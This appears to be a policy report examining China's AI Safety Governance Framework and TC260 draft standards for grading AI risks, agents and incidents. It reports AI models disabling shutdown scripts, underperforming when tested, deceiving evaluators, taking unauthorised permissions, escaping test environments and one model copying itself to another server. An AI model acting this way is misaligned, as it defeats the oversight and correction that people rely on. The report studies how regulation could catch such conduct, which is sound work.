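Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers this one of the most important changes. In a Chinese explainer that Sheehan and Singer translate, Hong writes that the second version "brought the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy considerations. Hong's examples are the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

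Hong is right about the emphasis, though both dangers were already in version 1.0, a year earlier. That version also contained the main measure against weapons, in a sentence about excluding sensitive data that closely matches the one Sheehan and Singer quote from version 2.0. Version 2.0 added detail and controls for extreme situations. Hong's phrase is also carefully limited, since a risk can enter "policy considerations" without affecting any system's grade.

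### Version 3.0: agents, deception and self-improvement

The third version followed on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the bodies that drafted it under the CAC's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI systems moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks", with models that plan over long periods, use tools and work across several applications.

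In the preface, TC260 raises a danger that was missing from version 1.0. It writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. In recursive self-improvement, a system helps to build a better system, which is then better at building the next. TC260 considers it an open question whether people will be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of this process, and calls for attention and vigilance.

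The principles have changed too. The principles in version 1.0 included timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). It also calls for active research into common international guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, in the same sentence that makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". Version 3.0 has a fifth principle that version 1.0 lacked, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Under this principle, China should build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control.

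The list of risks contains the most specific new material. Under the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations", TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people who evaluate it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. An accompanying box describes reported cases in which models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse after detecting that they were being tested, or broke out of an isolated test environment into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case resembles the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

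TC260 classifies all this, along with hallucination, as inherent risks of models. Under this classification, a tendency to deceive evaluators or resist shutdown is a property of the model and would exist before anyone chose an application for it.

The entries on cyberattack have shifted in the same direction. The 2024 version warned that people could misuse AI to attack networks. Version 3.0 keeps that concern and adds that attackers can now launch complex operations with instructions in everyday language. It also describes a case in which an agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries it out. In serious cases, this could cause widespread security incidents without warning. A second box refers to tests in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks and escaped the limits of the test environment.

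The framework also has a separate group of four risks for agents. Agents may misuse identities and permissions, plan badly or lose sight of the goal, use tools that an attacker has tampered with, or rely on corrupted memories. A separate appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents. It is nine pages long in the Chinese text, while the appendix on grading principles is three.

Most of these agent entries concern access and configuration. An agent with a stolen password is dangerous because of what the password gives it access to, however capable the agent is. Managing agents well can therefore reduce the risk of loss of control without measuring capability, though it does much less to limit weapons uplift.

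### Several meanings of "loss of control"

The phrase "loss of control" covers quite different things across the three versions. In version 1.0, it includes AI systems in finance or traffic that fail after improper use or an outside attack. In the weapons entry of version 2.0, it refers to losing control over knowledge. Version 3.0 uses 失控 ("loss of control") both for a single warehouse robot that malfunctions and disrupts the machines around it and for agents whose behaviour runs out of control. Elsewhere, it refers to AI that escapes human control (脱离人类控制).

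These dangers range from an industrial accident to something close to the strict loss of control that Stix and colleagues define. Counting how often the phrase appears would therefore exaggerate how much the Framework covers the extreme case. The unexpected behaviours in version 3.0 are better evidence of concern about that case, because resisting shutdown and deceiving evaluators are recognisable steps towards a system that people cannot correct.

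### How three factors become one level

The opening principles of version 3.0 briefly summarise the grading scheme before the three-page appendix on it. Risks should be graded from "dimensions such as" application scenario, intelligence level and application scale, and measures should match the grade. "Such as" translates 等, which usually leaves a list open, although Chinese drafters sometimes use it only to close one. If this list is open, a regulator could add weapons uplift as a fourth factor without contradicting the summary.

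The summary doesn't specify how the factors combine, so it's unclear whether capability alone could trigger a high risk level. If each factor were scored from one to five, the Shanghai laboratory's unreleased model, which copied itself to another server, might score one for scenario, five for intelligence and one for scale. A fairly simple program that helps run a provincial power grid might score five, two and four. These scores are invented, but they show that how the two systems rank would depend on the rule for combining the factors.

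| Rule for combining the scores | Self-copying laboratory model | Power grid program |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score decides | 5: extremely serious | 5: extremely serious |
| The average decides | 2.3: general | 3.7: major |
| The lowest score decides | 1: low | 2: general |

Intelligence level alone can raise a model to the top level only under the first rule. Under an average, a very capable model would also need a sensitive setting or many users. Under the last rule, it would stay at the bottom until it had both. The summary's wording is compatible with all three rules, so listing intelligence level as a factor does not by itself create a capability trigger.

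In practice, sector regulators may choose the rule. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme in version 2.0 as relatively high-level and report that its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it. A health regulator can sensibly adapt it for hospitals, and a transport regulator for cars, but neither is responsible for a general-purpose model in a laboratory. Such a model could go without a grade even if every sector graded its own applications well.

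Another difficulty is that intelligence level is a general measure, while the dangers are specific. A specialised protein-design tool might be of real help to someone building a biological weapon, yet seem less intelligent than an ordinary chatbot because it cannot plan or hold a conversation. A very able general model might contain little information about pathogens if its developer had removed the relevant data. Even if a high intelligence level were enough to place a system in the top tier, it would be only a rough proxy for weapons uplift, much as training computation is in Europe and California. It would work better for loss of control, where autonomy is part of the danger.

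Someone would also have to measure it, and TC260's account of models that hide their abilities during tests is a reason to distrust a low score. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, says that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails still has gaps. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes tests that change with the technology and the scenario, and a system that combines companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could also measure dangerous capabilities if testers were told to look for them.

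### Dangers with measures but no level

The Framework links dangers to measures in two ways. In the first, officials or companies assign a level to a risk and then choose measures of matching strictness. In the second, TC260 names a danger and recommends a measure against it without first assigning a level. The Framework treats catastrophic capabilities in the second way.

| Danger | What the text describes | What TC260 recommends |
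|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Less skill needed to make weapons (1.0); access for terrorists (2.0) | Exclude sensitive training data (1.0 and 2.0); trace end use (1.0) |
| Automated cyberattack | Cyber weapons that exploit flaws automatically (1.0); attacks that agents start themselves (3.0) | Remove features open to abuse (1.0); strengthen prevention of runaway agents (3.0) |
| Self-improvement | Progress that may outrun human foresight and control (3.0) | Attention and vigilance (3.0) |
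| Loss of control | Seizing control from people (1.0); resisting shutdown and deceiving evaluators (3.0) | Emergency controls in key sectors (1.0); circuit breakers and one-click control (2.0); monitoring, warning and emergency response (3.0) |

None of these passages mentions a risk level, so they don't class a model that can help with biological weapons as a major risk or a model that resists shutdown as an extremely serious one.

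This arrangement has some merit, because a measure without a level applies to everyone, and a developer cannot avoid it by arguing for a lower grade. Keeping weapons data out of training is a step taken before release, and it is sensible for small companies as well as frontier laboratories. Tying this particular precaution to a tier might even weaken it, since developers of models below the top level could conclude that they can ignore it.

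General precautions can fail. Excluding information from training data does not stop a model from finding it through retrieval, and version 2.0 warns that terrorists might obtain it this way. It also does not stop a criminal from training an open-source model further on their own data. Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot repair every copy at once. One-click control is therefore of little use once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

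Emergency shutdown can fail even where the developer keeps the only copy of the model. The reported cases in version 3.0 include models that disabled their shutdown scripts. A circuit breaker can still work if it sits outside the model's reach, such as in the power supply or a network the model cannot alter. A developer who follows the recommendation without testing it on a model that resists shutdown may have a circuit breaker that does not work.

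A capability tier could require a laboratory to act when a test shows meaningful weapons uplift, for example by pausing training, calling in outside evaluators, or keeping the model's weights off the open internet. The direct pairing of dangers and measures gives every developer the same general advice and sets no level at which stopping becomes mandatory.

### Wen Yuheng's yardstick

Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained version 3.0 on China Central Television two days after its release. In the full interview, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen was asked how a non-binding document can change what companies do. Wen called the Framework a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use when they supervise companies, and said that a company that follows it voluntarily will earn customers' trust.

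This account of soft pressure is plausible in China, where regulators had already used another of TC260's non-binding documents as a checklist for chatbot assessments. But that document had numbers that an assessor could check a service against, such as the 90% pass mark. The Framework's passages on self-improvement and loss of control contain nothing similar. An official could ask a developer whether it has a shutdown mechanism, but it would be harder to tell the developer that its model had become too capable to continue without one.

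Wen also describes grading as a changing balance between safety and innovation. In the excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the strictness of safety measures depends on the risks identified "during the process of innovation". In the Chinese interview, Wen adds that requirements should fall when the risk turns out to be lower. If Wen's reading is right, a developer could assess risk while building a model, and a dangerous test result could lead to stricter measures before release. But this is a scholar's interpretation, and it still leaves the developer to decide which results count as high risk.

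Version 3.0 may be firmer on open-source models. Wen's interviewer says that it identifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using them, and calls these prohibitions "red lines". Unlike a tier, a prohibition restricts what people may do with a model without changing the model's grade. Since the Framework is advisory, punishment for crossing a red line would also have to come from another law.

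### The four questions applied

| Question | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is graded? | AI systems, in principle | AI risks | AI risks |
| What raises the grade? | Features, functions and scenario; a separate capability threshold leads to registration | Scenario, intelligence level and scale | The same three factors, probably as an open list |
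| Before or after release? | Registered systems need protection from the design stage | Guidance covers the full life cycle, but scenario and scale depend on use | Guidance begins with development, but scenario and scale still depend on use |
| What duty follows, and does it bind? | Registration and safety protection, as advice | Measures suited to the level, as advice | Measures suited to the level, as advice |

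Version 1.0 would have been the simplest way to bring the Shanghai laboratory under oversight if TC260 had ever set a number for its threshold. Version 3.0 describes the laboratory's problem much better. It covers models that take resources without permission and resist shutdown, and it attributes this behaviour to the model itself. But the risk level still depends partly on scenario and scale of use, and the unreleased model has no scenario and almost no use. Of the three factors, only intelligence level could raise the model's grade, and the summary in the opening principles doesn't make clear whether that factor can decide the grade alone.

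## The 2026 draft national standard for grading AI applications

The Framework lists factors that should determine a risk level but leaves open how to combine them. On 15 July 2026, two months before version 3.0 came out, TC260 published a draft national standard under which the highest level prevails when several could apply. This rule seems to supply the part of a capability trigger that the Framework lacks, since one extreme danger would be enough to put a system in the top tier. But the draft may not cover a dangerous model in a laboratory, because it grades AI applications.

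The draft's Chinese title is 人工智能应用安全分类分级方法 ("security classification and grading methods for AI applications"), according to Mok's *Secretariat of the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of Standardization Administration*. China Briefing reports that developers and operators would use the method themselves. Companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC by the end of 2025, and algorithm filings of all kinds have since passed 6,000. Officials could hardly grade every system by hand.

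### From types of risk to a single level

As China Briefing describes it, the method has two stages. In the classification stage, the developer or operator works out what types of risk an application carries by looking at three aspects of it:

- **Scenario** is the sector and context, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services.
- **Task** is what the application does there: generate content, support a decision or control something autonomously. On one hospital ward, these might be a program that drafts discharge letters, another that suggests diagnoses and a third that adjusts ventilators.
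- **Intelligence capability** is the system's degree of capability and autonomy.

In the grading stage, the developer or operator estimates how likely the risks are and how severe their effects would be. The result is one of the Framework's five levels. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

The draft standard replaces scale of use, one of the Framework's three aspects, with task. Scale presumably still affects severity, because an error in a widely used tool hurts more people, but a model no longer starts with a low score simply because few people use it.

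The draft also changes the role of intelligence. The Framework treats it as one of the factors that determine the grade, whereas the draft uses it to help identify the types of risk and then sets the level by likelihood and severity. For example, an agent that can rent servers would have self-copying on its list of risks, while a spelling checker would not. The agent's level would then depend on how likely it is to copy itself and how much harm that would cause.

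China Briefing describes intelligence capability as "the degree of capability and autonomy", which combines two properties that often don't occur together. A factory controller may run all day without supervision but do only one thing, while a chatbot that can explain how to culture a pathogen is very capable but acts only when asked. A single scale that averaged the two properties could place both systems in the middle. China Briefing gives no test or threshold for either property.

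In May 2026 China's industry ministry and two other agencies issued a separate national standard that grades AI devices by how intelligent they are, according to CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* (2026). The aim was to bring common standards to a booming hardware market. A high grade is presumably a selling point in that market, but in a safety standard it would have to mean more scrutiny.

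China Briefing also names the top level without giving the harm that defines it. A separate industry standard on AI risk management gives some idea of how Chinese drafters write such definitions. Yicai's *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (2026) reports that this standard has four levels and was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. A low risk means an organisation suffers minor loss of property or reputation. A severe risk means its key business stops, its key data leak, or its property or reputation is gravely damaged.

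Those are all consequences. If TC260 also defines "extremely serious" by consequences, perhaps mass casualties or damage to national security, a pandemic would clearly qualify, but a model that could help cause one would qualify only if the grader judged the pandemic likely enough.

### What the highest-level rule compares

According to China Briefing, the overall level follows "the highest and strictest applicable standard". Whether capability alone can determine the grade under this rule depends on what the grader compares.

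Suppose a homework tutor is built on a frontier model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen. If the rule compares individual risks, the tutor might be low for privacy, general for wrong answers and extremely serious for weapons uplift, which would make the whole application extremely serious. If it compares the three aspects of the application, a very high intelligence capability would set the grade by itself, however safe the setting and the task, so the rule would be a capability trigger, at least for applications. The phrase could also mean that the stricter standard applies when an application falls under both a national and a sector standard. The tutor's grade would then depend partly on what the education authorities had written.

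The comparison of individual risks seems the most likely reading. In China Briefing's account, the three aspects have no levels to compare because they serve to identify types of risk. China's national standard for grading data has a similar rule, under which the worst harm to any affected party sets the level. This reading also fits China Briefing's suggestion that companies design their deployment scope and human oversight around a target tier, which would achieve little if the model's capability fixed the tier.

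On this reading, capability alone cannot decide the level, but the rule still helps with catastrophic risks. If the grader lists an extreme danger and rates it highly, a long list of harmless features cannot hide it the way it could if the ratings were averaged.

The appendix's list matters because a company grading its own product has little reason to look for dangers that aren't on it. China Briefing writes that the list's categories mirror those of Framework 2.0, which covered loss of control, but does not report whether the appendix mentions self-replication or weapons.

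Rating the danger is harder still, because catastrophic harms tend to be unlikely in any one application. Suppose a tutor has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people, while a hospital triage program is almost certain to contribute to 20 deaths. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths for the tutor and about 20 for the triage program. Yet a grader who scores likelihood and severity from one to five and multiplies them might rate the triage program higher, at 5 × 3 = 15 compared with 1 × 5 = 5 for the tutor.

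The tutor scores lower, although its expected death toll is fifty times higher, because the five-point scale puts only two points between 20 deaths and a million. TC260 could avoid this by rating any risk of the highest severity "major" or above, however unlikely it is. China Briefing mentions only a "comprehensive assessment" of the two factors, which is consistent with either approach.

### What counts as an application

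Grading can begin only once there is an AI application. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide from January, defines an AI application as a use of AI that operates in a stakeholder's setting to achieve an intended result, a definition taken from an international standard. The guide defines a foundation model separately, as one that can serve, or be adapted to, a wide range of tasks, and a note treats such a model as a component that can form part of many applications.

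The July draft probably defines the term as the January guide does, since the same committee is responsible for both documents and the guide refers readers to the national standard on grading.

The narrower scope appears to be deliberate. In version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 separates its guidelines for model research and development from those for building, operating and using applications. The draft standard also grades applications, whereas the Framework grades risks. This change is practical because an application has an owner and a purpose that a hospital or bank can describe on a form.

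Because the method grades applications, some dangerous models fall outside it. A model that a laboratory has trained but not yet put to use has no stakeholder's setting or intended result. A developer that publishes a model's weights may not be offering an application either. Each person who builds a product with those weights would have to grade it, and a criminal would not do so.

The draft standard probably also fails to cover models under test, because few companies would call a model's safety evaluation an application. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a CAC official, cited recent breakouts during such evaluations as a warning of extreme loss-of-control risks, according to 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

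A laboratory that lets its model write the company's code meets the January definition, because it is using AI in its own setting for an intended result and the definition doesn't require a public launch. The grading method would therefore reach further on internal use than the Interim Measures, which exempt anyone who doesn't offer a service to the public.

### What a grade would lead to

The January guide gives the levels a practical consequence. Many of the organisations that would have to follow its method helped to draft it, including the health commission's statistics centre, two of the largest state banks, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group.

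The guide divides the life of an application into seven stages, from planning to retirement, and puts grading in the planning stage, before anyone designs or builds the application. The organisation goes through these steps:

1. Judge whether the application is necessary and reasonable, given its effects on ethics, the economy and society.
2. Identify and classify its risks, using version 2.0 of the Framework.
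3. Assign one of the five levels, based on those risks, the safety attributes of the setting, the intelligence level and other factors.
4. Assess the safety maturity of every organisation that will build, deploy or operate the application.
5. Improve or replace any organisation whose maturity level is lower than the application's grade.
6. Choose safeguards and prepare plans for monitoring and emergencies.

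Maturity here means how well an organisation manages AI safety. Suppose an application is at the third risk level, considerable risk. The software company that builds it has a maturity level of four, but the clinic that will run it has a level of only two. The clinic would have to improve its practices or let a more capable organisation run the application.

This rule is sensible and would do some good for dangerous models, since a start-up with poor security should not hold weights that criminals or foreign intelligence services want to steal. The rule also applies to model developers in some cases, because the guide counts an organisation that creates or adapts a model among those that build and deploy the application. A laboratory that supplies the model for a high-grade product would therefore need high maturity too.

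But the rule governs who may handle an application. The guide contains no instruction, at any level, for a developer to stop, call in outside evaluators or keep the weights private. A leading laboratory with a large security team could reach the top maturity level and carry on with an extremely serious application. Step one, which comes before grading, covers whether to build the application at all.

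Grading early also has a drawback. If the developer plans to train a new model for the application, the model's intelligence level is only a forecast at the time of grading, and the model may turn out to have dangerous abilities that no one expected. The guide therefore needs a good way to revisit the grade later.

Under the draft, the organisation repeats its safety tests after a major risk event, or a marked change in setting, intelligence level or scale of service, to see whether the safety design still works. The project goes back to planning, where it would receive a new grade, only if the design fails. A jump in capability alone can therefore trigger a retest, which is more than most Chinese grading texts provide for, but it may not lead to a new grade.

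The tests depend on the type of application. For generated content, testers check the protections against illegal, misleading or inaccurate output and against tampering. For machines, they check that the device avoids unplanned collisions and does not shake violently or keep freezing. For major decisions, they check whether people can understand the result, whether it holds up despite interference with the input, and whether the model contains hidden backdoors.

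The guide includes no test of whether a system can copy itself, deceive testers or help with a weapon. If an update gave a customer-service agent the ability to move its weights to another server, the change in intelligence level would call for a retest, but the agent could keep its old grade by passing every check on its answers. An appendix allows a project to return to planning if someone discovers a new major safety risk at any stage, but does not require it.

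Like the Framework, the guide also recommends emergency controls, such as one-click takeover and a return to an earlier version, whatever the application's level.

TC260's secretariat issued the January text as version 1.0 of a draft for comment, and it is not clear whether a final version exists. China Briefing's article on the July standard mentions the practice guide but does not make clear whether it is final. Even a final version would be advisory. The maturity rule also depends on another unfinished document. According to USITO, a trade body for American technology companies in China, TC260 released a draft method for assessing AI security maturity on 26 August 2026. This appears to be the standard the guide refers to.

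### A hospital tool and a laboratory model

Two systems show where the method works and where it stops working. TC260 has not published comparable examples, so the ones here and their grades are this report's own. The first system is a modest program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays in 400 hospitals. The second is the Shanghai laboratory's frontier model, which copied itself to another server in an internal test. The example assumes that this model can also help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the laboratory has not yet decided what to do with the model.

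| Step | X-ray program | Laboratory model |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an application? | Yes, doctors use it to help read scans | No, it has no setting and no intended result |
| Scenario | Healthcare | None |
| Task | Decision support | None |
| Intelligence capability | Low | Very high |
| Main risks | Missed tumours, leaked patient records | Self-copying, weapons uplift |
| Likelihood and severity | Some errors are near certain across so many scans, and a few could cost lives | Extreme severity, but likelihood is hard to estimate without users or a setting |
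| Level | Considerable, perhaps major | None |
| What follows under the January guide | The supplier and the hospitals need matching maturity | Nothing |

The grading steps are easy to apply to the X-ray program. Its task is decision support because a doctor makes the final decision. Another draft on TC260's website would make that division of labour explicit. According to Lexis China, it requires physicians to review and confirm diagnostic recommendations from AI, and gives patients the right to refuse AI-assisted services. If hospitals let the program send patients for surgery without a doctor's review, its task would change and its grade would probably rise, even though the software would be no more capable.

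The first step rules out the laboratory model. The rest of its column shows what would happen if a conscientious engineer continued anyway. The engineer could fill in the intelligence capability and name two very serious risks, but would have to guess how likely they are.

If the laboratory gives the model to its own programmers as a coding agent, the model becomes an application. The setting is one company's software development, the task is autonomous control, and the risks include self-copying, which the laboratory has already observed. Under the highest-level rule, that risk alone could cause the whole application to be graded extremely serious, and the laboratory would then need the top maturity level.

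If it sells the model as a homework tutor, weapons uplift could have the same effect, provided that the grader checks for it and does not let low likelihood offset the severity. If it only publishes the weights, the model may have no grade, even though publishing the weights is the hardest of the three decisions to reverse.

The model is the same in all of these cases. The scheme covers a model only when it is used in an application, and the model's capability then affects the grade, sometimes decisively.

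### How far the draft has got

China Briefing reports that the public comment period ends on 13 September 2027. It describes the 14-month window as unusually long and takes it as a sign that TC260 expects substantial comment from industry. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives the same date and lists the draft as still in consultation.

The year is probably a typing error. Without the extra year, the deadline would be 13 September 2026, exactly 60 days after the release on 15 July. TC260 also set a 60-day deadline, 25 October, for the batch of standards it released on 26 August. According to USITO, however, it allowed only two weeks for two July practice guides, on AI browsers and on interaction between agents. The error could have started in an official notice or in an early report that others copied.

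If the deadline was in 2026, the committee has had the comments for almost three months and could finish the standard well before September 2027. It may already be too late to add a capability trigger through the consultation.

The group in charge of this work is new. TC260 announced a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. A group for emerging technologies, which also dealt with quantum computing, had previously handled most of the subject. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9, with deputies from the national computer emergency response centre, a Ministry of Public Security research institute and two other state bodies. (The newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, has since joined the group.)

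At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. The priorities TC260 published four days later are more practical. Grading AI applications comes first, followed by safety maturity, human-like interactive services, agent safety, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. None of the six is specifically about dangerous capabilities in frontier models, though work on agents could cover some of them.

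Sector-specific documents are being developed alongside the general method. At a meeting on 18 July, the members voted to release six of them for public comment, according to a Sina post, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). They cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. The draft for health would cover the X-ray program, but the laboratory model belongs to none of the six sectors.

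### Grading agents

Capability is most likely to gain weight in the grading of agents, because an agent's danger depends so much on what it can do unsupervised. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards. One of them would classify agent applications, and the newsletter AI Safety in China lists it among the six that TC260 wants within one or two years. According to the newsletter, most of the report concerns near-term problems such as leaked data and unauthorised tool use. The newsletter also notes proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene, which suggest some concern about losing control.

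A guide published in June 2026 by Xinhua's website, a state-backed research academy and other organisations already grades assistant agents from L1 to L5. L5 is the class with the best protection, able to withstand advanced and persistent attacks, though out of context a reader could mistake it for the most dangerous class. Buyers are supposed to match the level to the risk of their setting. This resembles the maturity rule in the January guide, except that it rates the product instead of the organisation.

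| Scheme (2026) | What is graded? | What raises the grade? | Before or after release? | What duty follows, and does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's draft standard | The application | The likelihood and severity of its risks, with the highest level prevailing | At planning, if organisations follow the January guide | None of its own; voluntary |
| TC260's January draft guide | The application, and the maturity of the organisations behind it | Risks, setting, intelligence level and other factors | At planning, with retests during operation | Maturity at least equal to the grade; advisory |
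| Industry standard on risk management | Risks in an AI system | The extent of the harm | Across the life cycle | Analysis and control of the risks; a recommended standard |
| Guide to assistant agents | The agent product | Stronger safeguards | When assessors test the product | Buyers match the level to their setting; advisory |

WG9 is also working on a mandatory national standard, which would have more force than any of these texts. Its members discussed progress on the standard at the July meeting. It could require every agent to have a shutdown mechanism that the agent cannot disable, or set stricter rules for agents that can obtain their own computing power. Its title is 智能体应用安全基本要求 (basic security requirements for agent applications), so this standard too might not apply to the laboratory's model until someone deploys the model.

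## Severity levels for AI incidents

Chinese officials use risk levels to describe what might go wrong with a system and severity levels to rank an event after it happens. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommended fatal doses, officials would assign a severity level to the resulting poisonings, separate from the chatbot's risk level.

China's Emergency Response Law, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (revised in 2024), sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four levels according to social harm, extent and similar factors: general, considerable, major and extremely serious. The Framework's five risk levels use the same four terms, with "low" added at the bottom. But a system's risk level doesn't determine whether it will cause an incident or how severe that incident would be. A low-risk system could still cause an extremely serious one.

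### The emergency guide for generative AI

TC260 adapted the four severity levels to AI in a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, the committee published a draft in December 2024 and adopted the guide on 15 September 2025. It wrote the guide for generative AI providers and for departments that handle incidents, to support the Interim Measures.

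That version appears to be current. TC260's January 2026 draft guide on AI applications refers readers to it for monitoring and emergency plans, and TC260 does not seem to have revised it since. Chinese officials are also working on an international counterpart at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The ITU's draft *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) lists MIIT as a source.

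The incident types come from GB/T 20986-2023, China's general standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories, of which AI Safety in China describes three. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, including AI that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data. Cyberattacks include tampering with a model and flooding a service with traffic until it fails. The general standard also has categories for abnormal network behaviour, for latent hazards such as unpatched flaws, and for incidents that fit no other category.

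LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) reports that TC260 considered causes, threats, attack methods and harms when it classified incidents. That list does not include the model's capability.

An incident's severity level depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the loss to the business, and the harm to society. The four levels are extremely serious (Level 1), major (Level 2), considerable (Level 3), and general (Level 4). AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2.

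The December 2024 draft included worked cases. Werner (2024), in *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, describes one in which an AI system produced misleading medical information and the response was to stop the information from spreading and correct it. The guide handles this sort of incident best because the provider can see the bad answer, withdraw it and repair the model.

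### Reporting and shutdown

According to Digital Policy Alert, companies should report Level 1 to 3 incidents immediately and Level 4 incidents through routine reporting. The guide is advisory, so any binding duty to report must come from other rules, such as those on cybersecurity and data.

AI Safety in China lists suspending the service and retraining the model among the containment measures, but doesn't tie either to a particular level. Providers are supposed to prepare their own emergency measures for each category and level of incident, so after a Level 3 leak, one company might suspend its chatbot while another fixed the leak and kept the chatbot running.

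TC260's January draft connects shutdown to severity by recommending that operators be able to shut an application down or switch to a backup, especially for major incidents. Where machines share a space with people, operators should install a manual stop control that is easy to use. The sentence on shutdown runs together the Chinese words for "shall" and "should" (应宜), which makes it hard to tell how firm the recommendation is meant to be. The draft also doesn't specify when an operator must shut an application down.

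The provider is also the first to judge the incident's severity. If it rates a leak as "general" instead of "considerable", it avoids immediate reporting, and outsiders may not learn enough to challenge the rating.

### AI in national emergency planning

The guide is part of a larger effort to prepare for AI emergencies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 continues this policy. According to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), the plan calls for managing AI risks over the full life cycle, including safety monitoring and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that this is the first five-year plan to mention AI safety.

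The most important document is the national emergency plan, *国家突发事件总体应急预案*, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in February 2025 to replace a 2005 plan. It mentions "AI security" (人工智能安全) once, at the end of a long list of things authorities should monitor.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) infer from AI's place on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The authorities may well be, but the list is weak evidence for it. It also includes traffic conditions, plant pests and the movement of people, so a place on it means only that officials should watch the subject.

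The plan's classification of emergencies does not include AI. It has four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health events, and social safety events, which include terrorism. An AI incident would have to fall under one of them. A runaway agent that disabled a network would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan puts under accidents and assigns to the CAC. If a chatbot had helped someone start an epidemic, the National Health Commission would be responsible for the health response, as it would for a natural epidemic.

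This makes some sense, since patients need the same hospital beds whether or not a chatbot was involved. But the health authorities cannot withdraw a model or secure its weights. The plan calls for case-by-case analysis and a coordinated response when emergencies overlap or set off others, but it does not name an agency for AI.

### Where loss of control and weapons uplift would fit

The newsletter AI Safety in China finds that the guide "does not explicitly address frontier risks" and refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks, with no mention of loss of control or other dangerous misuse. Trivium China takes a similar view in the headline of *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). However, the guide's categories are broad enough to cover some of these events without naming them.

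The levels below are estimates based on the three measures of harm, since TC260 has not graded any of these cases.

| Event | Closest type of incident | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot leaks a million medical records | Data security | 2 (major) |
| The Shanghai laboratory's model copies itself to another server during a test and does no damage | Abnormal behaviour, if the guide applies at all | 4 (general) or none |
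| A model escapes a test and steals the answers from another company | Cyberattack | 4 or 3, if the company loses little else |
| A runaway agent disables a country's payment system | Cyberattack | 1 (extremely serious) |
| A chatbot helps a novice grow a pathogen, and nobody is hurt | Content security | 4 or none |
| The same novice releases the pathogen and causes an epidemic | Content security, and a public health emergency | 1 |

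Weapons uplift fits the content category fairly well. If instructions for hacking count as harmful output, instructions for growing a pathogen should count too. The guide recommends monitoring a model's inputs and outputs in real time, which might catch such a conversation. But a monitor that relies on keyword lists could miss it if the lists lacked the right words or a careful novice avoided the listed ones.

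The guide fits loss of control less well, partly because it covers services. The Shanghai laboratory offers no service, so the guide probably wouldn't apply to its test. If an AI service open to the public copied itself, a reviewer could classify the incident under abnormal behaviour or the residual category, but its severity level would still depend on the damage.

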